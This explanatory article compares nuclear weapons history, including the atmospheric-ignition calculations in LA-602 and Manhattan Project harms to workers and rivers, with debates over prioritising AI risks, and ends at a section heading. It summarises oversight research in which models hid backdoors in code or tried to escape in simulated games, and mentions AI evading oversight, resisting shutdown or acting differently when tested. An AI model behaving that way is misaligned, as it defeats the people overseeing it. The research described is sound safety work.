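# Nuclear weapons as an analogy for AI risk, and which dangers were given attention first

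## Two technologies and the question of which danger to treat first

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with nuclear weapons. Both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and have led experts to warn of global harm. One use of the comparison is to decide which dangers deserve attention first, but people draw opposite lessons from the same history.

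Nuclear weapons brought several kinds of danger within two decades. They could destroy cities and, later, perhaps whole countries. Workers faced hazards making them, and tests put radioactive material into milk. Some writers conclude from this history that society should put the chance of an AI catastrophe ahead of AI's pollution, water use or effect on jobs, while others conclude that harms already under way should come first. Both sides rely on checkable claims about what people worried about from the 1940s through the 1960s.

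### Fission, fusion and fallout

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from the nuclei of atoms. In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium or plutonium atom into lighter nuclei, which releases energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons split more nuclei in a growing chain reaction. In a weapon, dozens of rounds of fission take about a millionth of a second, according to the US Department of Defense's *Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects*. *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of a US government text, gives the explosive energy from the complete fission of one pound of uranium or plutonium as equal to that of about 8,000 tons of TNT. Engineers therefore state a weapon's yield in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions). The bombs of 1945 yielded very roughly 20 kilotons each.

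An atomic bomb, as the term is usually used, relies on fission alone. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, adds fusion, in which light nuclei such as those of hydrogen join to form a heavier one. Nuclei repel each other, so fusion needs enormous heat, which a fission explosion supplies. In the common two-stage design, X-rays from a fission device carry energy to a second stage, where hydrogen isotopes fuse and release fast neutrons. These neutrons cause a great deal of further fission. The first thermonuclear device, which the United States exploded in 1952, yielded 10.4 megatons, about 500 times as much as a 1945 bomb.

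Fallout is radioactive material that a nuclear explosion lifts into the air and later settles on land, water and food. Where it settles depends largely on the height of the burst. If the fireball touches the ground, even a one-kiloton explosion draws up thousands of tons of earth, and the heavier dust soon falls around the site and downwind, where it stays dangerous for weeks. In a higher burst, most of the debris rises into a cloud that circles the hemisphere for months and falls thinly over a wide area. Fallout contains hundreds of radioactive substances, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and they decay at very different rates. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in eight days, and caesium-137 in about 30 years. Strontium-90 matters most for later events because the body absorbs it into bones and teeth as if it were calcium. The atmospheric tests of the 1950s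 and 1960s spread it so widely that, according to the EPA, everyone is exposed to small amounts.

A nuclear weapon does harm on two time scales. Blast and fire kill within minutes, but they kill large numbers only if someone uses the weapon against people. Fallout does harm more slowly, and it can reach people in peacetime, even from a test that goes as planned.

### From fission to the test ban, 1938–1963

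The dates below come from the US Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* for 1938 to 1950 and for 1951 to 1970. The Castle Bravo entry comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in uranium |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, writes to President Roosevelt that powerful bombs may be possible |
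| January 1942 | Roosevelt approves production of an atomic bomb |
| August 1942 | The US Army sets up what becomes known as the Manhattan Project |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists carry out the first nuclear test, Trinity, in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
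| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents a US plan for international control to the United Nations; the Soviet Union opposes it |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic device |
| January 1950 | President Truman orders faster work on a thermonuclear weapon |
| October 1952 | The United States explodes the first thermonuclear device |
| 1 March 1954 | The US test Castle Bravo yields 15 megatons, against a prediction of 6 to 7, and its fallout reaches islanders, servicemen and a Japanese fishing crew |
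| October 1958 | A moratorium on testing begins |
| September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing, with 50 atmospheric tests in 60 days |
| October 1962 | The United States and the Soviet Union confront each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba |
| 5 August 1963 | The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty |

The treaty, which many American sources call the Limited Test Ban Treaty, banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. Choosing entries for a chronology means judging what mattered. The US Department of Energy's chronology lists the launch of a nuclear submarine and the start-up of a particle accelerator in early 1954 but omits Castle Bravo.

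### AI's present harms and its possible catastrophes

Most current argument about AI concerns general-purpose systems, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. Developers train them on very large amounts of data, and both training and use require compute, meaning running time and computing hardware, which is housed in data centres.

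Proximate harm here means damage that is already happening, or that is local and near in time. One example is bias, since a model that learns from past hiring decisions can repeat the prejudice in them. Data centres draw electricity from local grids, and many use water for cooling. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, counts energy, water and discarded devices among AI's environmental costs and warns that these could become locked in unless developers plan for them early. Job loss is also a proximate harm, though it is partly a forecast. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the evidence available in February 2026 suggested that demand for entry-level workers in creative professions was falling, though total employment might not be.

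Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large part of humanity. It includes extinction risk, the chance that nobody survives. When people discuss such risks from AI, they usually mean either misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person or a state uses AI to do great damage, for instance by building a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. In loss of control, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. According to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, this could happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Experts disagree widely about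 how likely loss of control is.

Proximate and catastrophic dangers differ in timing and scale, but the same cause can produce both. Misuse of AI already produces proximate harms such as scams and fake intimate images, and it could also lead to engineered pandemics. Nuclear fallout is likewise a local harm after a test but would be part of the catastrophe in a large war.

Official assessments of AI differ in how much of this range they cover. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. According to UN News (2026), that panel's preliminary report, released in July, treats economic, security, environmental and human rights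 effects together. It also warns that nothing guarantees AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026).

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. The narrower scope does not necessarily mean that they consider bias or water use less important, and they kept a chapter on the labour market. They also note that evidence about AI's risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave society exposed. This difficulty affects any ranking of the risks, and it is worst for catastrophes, because nobody can collect data on an extinction the way they can sample a polluted river. This is one reason people turn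 to history for guidance.

### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy carries a conclusion from a familiar case, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might also hold living creatures. The resemblances were real but gave his conclusion very little support.

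Counting resemblances is therefore a poor way to test an analogy, because only those that bear on the conclusion matter. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do.

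The differences in an analogy need as much scrutiny as the similarities. Comparing heat to a flowing fluid helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction. The total quantity of a fluid stays the same as it flows, but physicists found that heat is not conserved in this way. The philosopher Mary Hesse held that this made the comparison unacceptable, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Her general rule was that an analogy fails once the target is found to lack an essential property of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the rule too strict as Hesse stated it, since a difference can be essential for one conclusion and irrelevant to another.

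Uranium is scarce and bulky, whereas anyone who has a copy of an AI model can copy it again at almost no cost. This difference is a serious problem for a proposal to control AI the way governments control uranium. But it doesn't show that AI is safe, and it may even add to the worry.

The argument for putting AI catastrophe first is roughly that nuclear weapons and AI both bring local harms and a possible global one, that people rightly put the global danger first with nuclear weapons, and that they should therefore do the same with AI. The opposite argument is that attention to local harms such as fallout came first, or achieved more, so AI's local harms should come first. Either argument can fail if people did not in fact rank the dangers that way, or if they did but were mistaken. It can also fail if the two technologies differ in a relevant way. For example, if a single measure would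 reduce both AI's nearer harms and its larger ones, there might be little need to rank them, whatever was true of nuclear weapons.

### What the nuclear comparison is used for

Much confusion comes from treating "the nuclear analogy" as one argument. Its most modest use is to show how large the stakes are, as in the one-sentence statement of 2023 that named extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This use supports only the conclusion that the danger deserves serious thought, so it depends less on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

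A more ambitious use of the analogy is to borrow policies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, describes proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, and for a government effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. Close resemblance matters more for this purpose, since an inspection system that works on reactors may not work on software. Hatz points out that failed policies are also useful because they show what not to copy.

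The remaining use of the analogy, and the main subject here, is to argue from nuclear history about which dangers should get attention first. People often move to this argument from the one about stakes, reasoning that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, so its other harms can wait. That conclusion needs evidence about how attention to one danger affects attention to another, which the size of the stakes does not provide.

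The choice of analogy can also decide which danger ranks first before anyone has argued for that ranking. Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology when discussing irreversible, global risk, and with the Industrial Revolution when discussing jobs, pollution and water. Makrehchi means the comparisons to complement one another, but dividing them this way leaves the nuclear side with only catastrophes. The nuclear programme also had workers, waste and people living nearby, and a fair comparison has to include them.

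### Officials, scientists and the public

"Prioritised" is also ambiguous. It can mean that officials acted on one danger first, that scientists warned of it first, or that the public feared it first. These may not happen together. Einstein's letter brought scientists' warning to Roosevelt in 1939, but Roosevelt did not approve production of a bomb until January 1942. The public had no say in either, because the work was secret. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, yet most Americans were astounded to learn of it after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project*. Because of this secrecy, public silence about nuclear danger before August 1945 is not evidence of what people would have feared had they known.

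Each meaning also calls for its own evidence. Budgets, orders and treaties record what officials did, though not always why. Letters, reports and petitions record scientists' warnings, though often those of only a few scientists. Evidence about the public comes from opinion polls, protests and newspapers. The test ban shows how easily the three can be confused. Radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes scientists and the public speaking out as they gradually became aware of fallout. According to the same account, the treaty followed more than eight years of negotiation, so diplomats were working on it by 1955, about four years before those deposits were found.

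## Atmospheric ignition, 1942–1946: a catastrophe calculated before the first test

In the summer of 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already interested in a bigger weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would start fusion in a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller asked whether the same heat might also start fusion in the air. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy when they fuse. If that energy heated the nearby air enough for more nitrogen to fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet, which is known as atmospheric ignition.

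Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, checked the idea. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and thought that Teller was soon convinced. Meanwhile, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, had taken the worry to Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago laboratory, at a lake in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's account, but Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it in July 1943. Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer concluded that only further experiments could rule out a runaway reaction. Teller said in an interview on Web of Stories that Compton made the matter one of the main arguments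 for a separate laboratory.

At Los Alamos, Emil Konopinski studied the problem in more detail, and Bethe thought his work settled it before the Trinity test of July 1945. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the decision to go ahead rested on theory. The mathematician Richard Hamming later said he was asked, shortly before the test, to check the arithmetic. He found no mistake but pointed out that no experiments supported the formulas for nitrogen and oxygen. The man who had brought him the problem replied that he wanted only the arithmetic checked.

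Most of the physicists seem to have stopped worrying by the time of the Trinity test. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would set the atmosphere on fire. Yet when the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. According to *The Berkeley summer study*, a Los Alamos anniversary article, the test ended the worry.

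A similar question came up in Germany. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no clear answer. Hitler joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. According to Nautilus, though, the German project stalled because its scientists doubted they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war.

### The calculation in LA-602

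Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They finished it in August 1946, 13 months after Trinity, and it stayed secret until the 1970s. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, so they calculated and compared the two rates. When they did not know a quantity, they deliberately chose a value that exaggerated the danger.

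In its estimate of the energy gained, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* treats the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei as the main threat, because the other common nuclei in air, such as oxygen, are more stable. The most energetic likely reaction produces a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The paper assumes that every reaction releases this much energy.

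They also needed to know how often colliding nuclei would fuse. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective size of one nucleus as a target for another. The three had no measurement, so they used the geometric size of the nuclei, as if every direct hit led to fusion. At low speeds, nuclei rarely get close enough to react because they repel each other. The three made a second version of the calculation that allowed for this repulsion.

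The losses come mainly from electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give it off as X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape and do nothing to keep the region hot. The result of the comparison is a ratio, which the three called the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss to radiation ÷ rate of energy gain from fusion

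If the ratio is above 1, the hot region cools and the fire dies out. They found it was above 1 at every temperature. They wrote in their abstract, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, "The energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions."

The safety factor shrinks as the air gets hotter, however, falling to 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. That is a small margin when the planet is at risk. But real explosions heat the atmosphere to only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke, and nitrogen nuclei seldom fuse at that temperature. LA-602 estimates that reaching the dangerous range would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

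Even then, a growing fire would lose energy faster. In a large enough ball of hot air, the X-rays would collide with electrons before escaping and, on average, take energy from them. Physicists call such collisions Compton scattering, after the Arthur Compton whom Oppenheimer had gone to see.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but left open a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way than the one modelled. It also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to be catastrophic worldwide. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, the paper called further work highly desirable.

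### Compton's three in a million

The probability most often cited for this episode is three in a million. It comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, based on an interview with Compton. As Nautilus retells it, Compton decided that the project should proceed only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the scientists' estimate supposedly met that condition.

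The figure of three in a million has changed in the retelling. Horgan's account and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) put it at "slightly less" than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million, and calls the story apocryphal. Versions also differ on whether three in a million was the most risk that Compton would accept or the risk that the physicists calculated.

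When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived Buck's story in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been any chance of ignition. Bethe agreed that there must be no nuclear war, but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good ones. Nautilus also raises doubts about the interview, because many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat almost word for word what Compton had written in a memoir three years earlier.

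Compton may still have had such a limit in mind. By Bethe's account, he never saw the later calculations and went on worrying after others had stopped. But LA-602 compares two rates to find which is larger, and that method does not produce a probability. To get odds of three in a million, someone would have had to estimate the chance that the physics was wrong. That chance is never quite zero, as weapon designers learned when they misjudged the yield of Castle Bravo in 1954, but Bethe did not describe anyone trying to calculate it.

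Soon after the war, according to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense". Wiescher and Langanke argue that ignition could not have been called impossible in 1945, because nobody had measured the cross sections. This objection seems weak for a bomb the size of Trinity, because its temperatures were far below the dangerous range. It was stronger for the much larger weapons that Teller wanted to build.

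### Doing the sums first

Writers on AI have drawn several lessons from the episode. The simplest is that before people try a technology, they should work out whether it could destroy humanity. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has helped to found two organisations that work on existential risks. In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (2015), he called LA-602 probably the first piece of research on such risks and urged AI researchers to study the dangers beforehand, as the Manhattan Project's scientists had.

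Tallinn dates LA-602 to six months before Trinity, but it came more than a year after. The error does not ruin the argument, because Bethe and Konopinski had done earlier calculations. But it makes the precedent look more complete than it was, since before the test the physicists had a theoretical argument that depended on a quantity they had not measured.

No outside reviewers checked the calculations. The people who did were building the bomb, and Teller, who had raised the danger, was also the hydrogen bomb's keenest advocate. They turned out to be right, and Teller spoke up in 1942 when he could easily have kept quiet. But internal review might not have worked as well if the question had been harder or the answer less welcome, which matters to anyone who wants AI companies to follow this example.

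The episode supports a fairly modest claim about priorities, that it was sensible to look at the catastrophe early and that doing so didn't require anyone to neglect a nearer harm. Three years before the first test, a few physicists examined the worst outcome they could think of, and this used very little of the project's resources. Teller put the group that worked with him on this and other problems at not much more than half a dozen people. There is no sign that their work took anything away from the radiation precautions at Trinity.

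### Tegmark's Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called on AI companies to do a calculation of their own, of the "Compton constant". This is the probability that people will lose control of artificial superintelligence, a system better than humans at every intellectual task. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," Tegmark told The Guardian.

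The proposal appears in a paper on scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels and colleagues, a group that includes Tegmark, had language models play four games in which one model tried to misbehave and another tried to stop it. In one game, a model hid a malicious feature in a computer program and a second model looked for it. The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale, which chess players use, and fitted curves that relate skill at each game to general ability. They used the curves to predict how well a supervisor would do against an opponent 400 points stronger. In chess, a player with that disadvantage can expect to score about one point in eleven games.

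| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden villain in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious feature in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These predictions already allow for supervision in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. The result for Debate is also worse than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

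Tegmark told The Guardian that, by his own calculations, a highly advanced AI would be 90% likely to threaten humanity's existence. That is close to the failure rate in the two hardest games. But the models in these games tried to deceive or escape because the researchers had told them to, and Engels and colleagues note that acting out an escape differs greatly from a real loss of control. They hope that applying the same method to more realistic tests will eventually give an estimate of the Compton constant.

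Tegmark also expects that a figure that several companies agreed on would create the "political will" for global safety rules. In 1945, agreement among the physicists instead removed a reason not to test. A shared estimate of 90% for AI might well alarm governments, but a shared estimate of one in a million would reassure them, whether or not it was correct. Companies with a product to release would have an obvious interest in the lower number.

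### A risk that returns

Some writers contrast atmospheric ignition with AI. They argue that after Trinity, everyone could see that the atmosphere had not caught fire, and the remaining danger lay in what people would do with the bomb. Each new AI model, however, can do things that earlier models could not, so the question of control comes up again every time.

Engels and colleagues give a formula for such a repeated risk. Suppose that the chance of permanently losing control is *p* on each occasion and that occasions come at regular intervals of length τ. The probability of still being in control after time *t* is then

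P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If *p* is 1% and the occasions come monthly, the probability falls to one half in just under six years. If *p* is three in a million, that takes about 19,000 years. The formula assumes *p* stays the same, but in practice it might rise as models become more capable or fall as people get better at controlling them. Still, the formula shows why a risk that seems acceptable once may not be acceptable if taken repeatedly.

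Trinity did not permanently settle whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which makes the contrast less sharp. The reassurance in LA-602 depended partly on the size of the bombs then under consideration. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the fear of a chain reaction in the air persisted throughout the testing programme, and the much larger yields of hydrogen bombs made it more serious. Underwater tests also raised fears of fusion in the oceans.

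A measurement did much more than Trinity to settle the matter. According to a history by Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the physicist Alexander Zucker began building a machine in 1951 to fire nitrogen nuclei at high speed. He and a colleague, Harry Reynolds, measured the cross section that LA-602 had to assume, and found it too small for ignition to be a credible threat. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

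The nuclear question therefore came up again with each larger bomb, much as the AI question comes up again with each stronger model. Nitrogen nuclei behave the same way in every explosion, so once physicists knew how readily the nuclei fuse, they could settle the question even for bombs that nobody had built. A successful test of one AI model gives no comparable assurance about the next.

### Whether AI has anything like the physics

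Nobody yet has a theory of AI that would let them calculate a system's dangers before building it, as nuclear physics let Bethe calculate the risk of atmospheric ignition before the first test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would limit how much compute developers can use for training. Limiting what the trained systems can do would be preferable, according to the commentary, but no one can confidently predict this before training. Prediction remains difficult after training because, as Makrehchi observes, modern AI systems are often black boxes that can fail in unforeseen ways.

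The curves Engels and colleagues fitted are a step towards a theory. In several of their games, a model's skill rises roughly in a straight line with its general ability. However, the line comes from existing models, and no known law requires it to continue for a superhuman one. A capable system might also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem Zucker and Reynolds did not have with nitrogen.

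Without a theory, most estimates come from asking people. Their answers are often called P(doom), a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. There is no standard method for calculating it, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, asked of the audience before a Harvard event. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% from 241 AI models, though their answers probably reflect the surveys and arguments in their training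 data.

Critics of a Compton constant can therefore reply that a probability with no theory behind it is only an opinion, which seems true of the current estimates. Hamming could check the arithmetic in 1945 and identify exactly which quantity lacked evidence, but nobody can do that with a survey answer. A limit such as Compton's supposed three in a million would be useless here, because estimates that differ tenfold between two groups of people cannot show whether the risk is above or below it.

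But that isn't a reason to ignore the opinions. If the researchers' median of 5% were a thousand times too high, the real risk would still be about 17 times Compton's limit. The lack of a theory isn't reassuring, because it also prevents anyone from showing that the risk is negligible, as Bethe did for ignition.

There may be more to learn from how LA-602 handled unknown quantities. It replaced them with pessimistic values and checked whether the fire would still go out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends a similar approach when nobody can estimate a probability precisely. Researchers can still ask which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment and which safeguards work under a wide range of conditions. For instance, a developer could assume that a model is trying to escape and then test whether it is able to. This test would be most convincing for weak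 models. The safety margin would shrink as models became more capable, as the safety factor in LA-602 did with rising temperature, and AI researchers do not yet know how to calculate where it would run out.

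## Workers, rivers and downwind residents in the Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

In 1942, the year Arthur Compton heard that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, scientists at his Chicago laboratory had begun to worry about the health effects of the radiation they worked with every day. Compton set up a Health Division and hired Robert Stone, a radiologist from the University of California, to direct it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Compton gave the division two equally important aims, protecting the project's workers and protecting the public from any hazards the project created.

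### Setting limits for workers

The doctors had a recent disaster to learn from. After the First World War, workers who painted luminous dials with radium absorbed some of it, and many died. The Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation in charge of the bomb project, wrote in an internal history of its medical programme that memories of the dial painters were still "very vivid". Most absorbed radium leaves the body, but the rest settles mainly in the bones, and years later it can stop the body making blood cells or cause bone cancer.

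The doctors also knew roughly how much radium a person could carry without apparent harm, so they could estimate a limit for another radioactive substance by comparing the energy the two gave off. They judged plutonium to be about a tenth as toxic as radium once it was in the bone. But the body gets rid of plutonium more slowly, so more of it stays.

The accepted American limit for radiation from outside the body was 0.1 roentgen a day (the roentgen is a unit of exposure to X-rays and gamma rays). The Manhattan District conceded that knowledge of safe exposures was "not well-founded" and paid for research to improve it. Meanwhile, workers in the plutonium plants wore film badges and pocket meters, doctors counted their blood cells, and managers frequently moved people from high-radiation to low-radiation areas.

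Speed and secrecy made research into these hazards harder. Laboratories and some plants were already using the materials when the research began. Security rules kept related projects from exchanging more than the minimum of information, so researchers sometimes repeated one another's work. At the end of 1946, the Manhattan District nevertheless concluded that its methods had given "complete protection" to people working on plutonium production. The Army was assessing its own work, and it was too early for slow-developing cancers to have appeared.

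The accident record has a similar limitation, because it captures falls and burns much better than a cancer that takes 20 years to develop. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project had 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945, a rate about 62% below that of private industry, and it won a national safety award.

The wish to protect workers also led to one of the project's worst abuses. Stafford Warren, a radiologist from the University of Rochester, was the project's chief medical officer. In December 1944 he called for "a limited number of careful human experiments" with plutonium, according to *Atomic Bodies, Atomic Landscapes* (McGuffie, 2023), a history of the project's doctors and biologists. Doctors at Rochester and Oak Ridge injected hospital patients with plutonium without telling them. The doctors expected the patients to die soon of the conditions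 that had brought them to hospital, which would allow autopsies. Hymer Friedell, Warren's deputy, oversaw the injections at Oak Ridge.

### Salmon in the Columbia River

The project made its plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, in reactors cooled by water from the Columbia, a major salmon river. In August 1943, more than a year before the first Hanford reactor started up, the University of Washington created the Applied Fisheries Laboratory under Lauren Donaldson, a professor of fisheries. According to the University of Washington Libraries' *History of the Applied Fisheries Laboratory*, the laboratory's task was to find ways to judge the hazards of radiation in water near atomic plants.

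Warren arranged his first meeting with Donaldson through a civilian research agency and at first told him nothing about the reactors or the bomb. Donaldson's group began by exposing adult salmon to 25, 50 or 100 roentgens of X-rays, then bred them and counted how many eggs died. Donaldson hoped to follow the effects over several generations, but Warren wanted faster results and pressed for doses ten times as high. Warren had justified the laboratory to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, as a way to protect the river's fisheries. But as McGuffie shows, he was also using the fish to anticipate what an atomic bomb would do to people.

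In 1945 the project built a second fish laboratory, a hut beside Hanford's third reactor, and piped in the reactor's used cooling water. Dick Foster, one of Donaldson's graduate students, ran it and kept young salmon in 20 troughs. Some held undiluted waste water, some a mixture of waste and river water, and some only river water for comparison. The waste water began to flow on 23 July, a week after the Trinity test.

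Within days, 42 of 50 salmon in one trough died overnight. Foster, whom the project had hired to find out whether its waste was harmful, assumed that radiation had killed them, but he found no sign of it when he dissected them. More fish died at the end of August and again in October. The project had not told Foster what was in the waste and kept reactor operations secret from him, and it took him months to work out that the deaths coincided with refuelling. Operators were using a lubricant called Calol to push spent fuel out of the reactor, and it was washing into his troughs.

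After allowing for the lubricant, Foster still found that fish in undiluted waste water died more often and grew less than fish in river water. Young fish in weak mixtures did much better, which was reassuring because the river diluted the waste quickly. In April 1945 a surveyor measured 34°C at the reactor's outlet, when the river was at 6.3°C. About a sixth of a mile downstream, the waste water had cooled to around 7°C.

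Fish can concentrate radioactive material that the river has diluted, which mattered to anyone who ate them. John Healy, a chemical engineer at Hanford, dissected fish from Foster's troughs and measured the radioactivity in their organs. He estimated that radioactive sodium had reached 30 to 50 times its concentration in the water. In a later experiment, the biologist Karl Herde also found radioactive phosphorus, which lasts much longer than radioactive sodium.

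The original plan for Foster's laboratory included a study over several generations, in which he would tag young salmon, release them and breed from those that returned three years later. Warren and his fellow doctors vetoed the study in June 1945 because they wanted quick results. The project therefore looked for harm to fish very early, but mostly for harm that would appear within months. After the war, according to McGuffie, Hanford's biologists used their laboratory results to resist a survey of the river by the US Public Health Service.

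The Nuclear Museum describes the project's standards for waste as relatively low. The river and the wind both carried radioactive material away from Hanford, which went on making plutonium for decades. The clean-up is still under way, and the US Department of Energy estimates that the remaining work will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### How much water and electricity the project used

The third reactor's pumps drew 35,000 gallons of river water a minute, or about 50 million gallons a day. If the other two wartime reactors drew as much, Hanford took around 150 million gallons a day from the Columbia. Most of this went back into the river, so the quantity mattered less than the heat, chemicals and radioactivity the water carried. Hanford's water use is therefore a poor match for disputes about data centres, which are often about how much water the centres use up.

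Oak Ridge, Tennessee, needed electricity to separate the kind of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who managed the project's sites, wrote in a 1987 memoir that Oak Ridge consumed one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. Later writers have often repeated the claim, and it appears on a historical marker described in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*.

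The claim is wrong by a factor of about 16. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked it against wartime records. Oak Ridge's consumption peaked in August 1945, at about 200 million kilowatt-hours for the month. The country was then generating about 22,700 million kilowatt-hours a month, so

Oak Ridge's share = 200 ÷ 22,700 ≈ 0.9%

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that supplied the site's electricity. Oak Ridge could draw up to 310 megawatts, about an eighth of the company's 2,507-megawatt capacity.

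Even 0.9% is a large share for one site. The largest plant at Oak Ridge used about 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours by the end of July 1945, roughly 100 times the energy that the Hiroshima bomb released. But a comparison with AI's demand for power should use the smaller national figure, or state that the larger one is regional. Because the work was secret, the project also cannot show whether the public would have accepted such a demand.

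### Plans for fallout at Trinity

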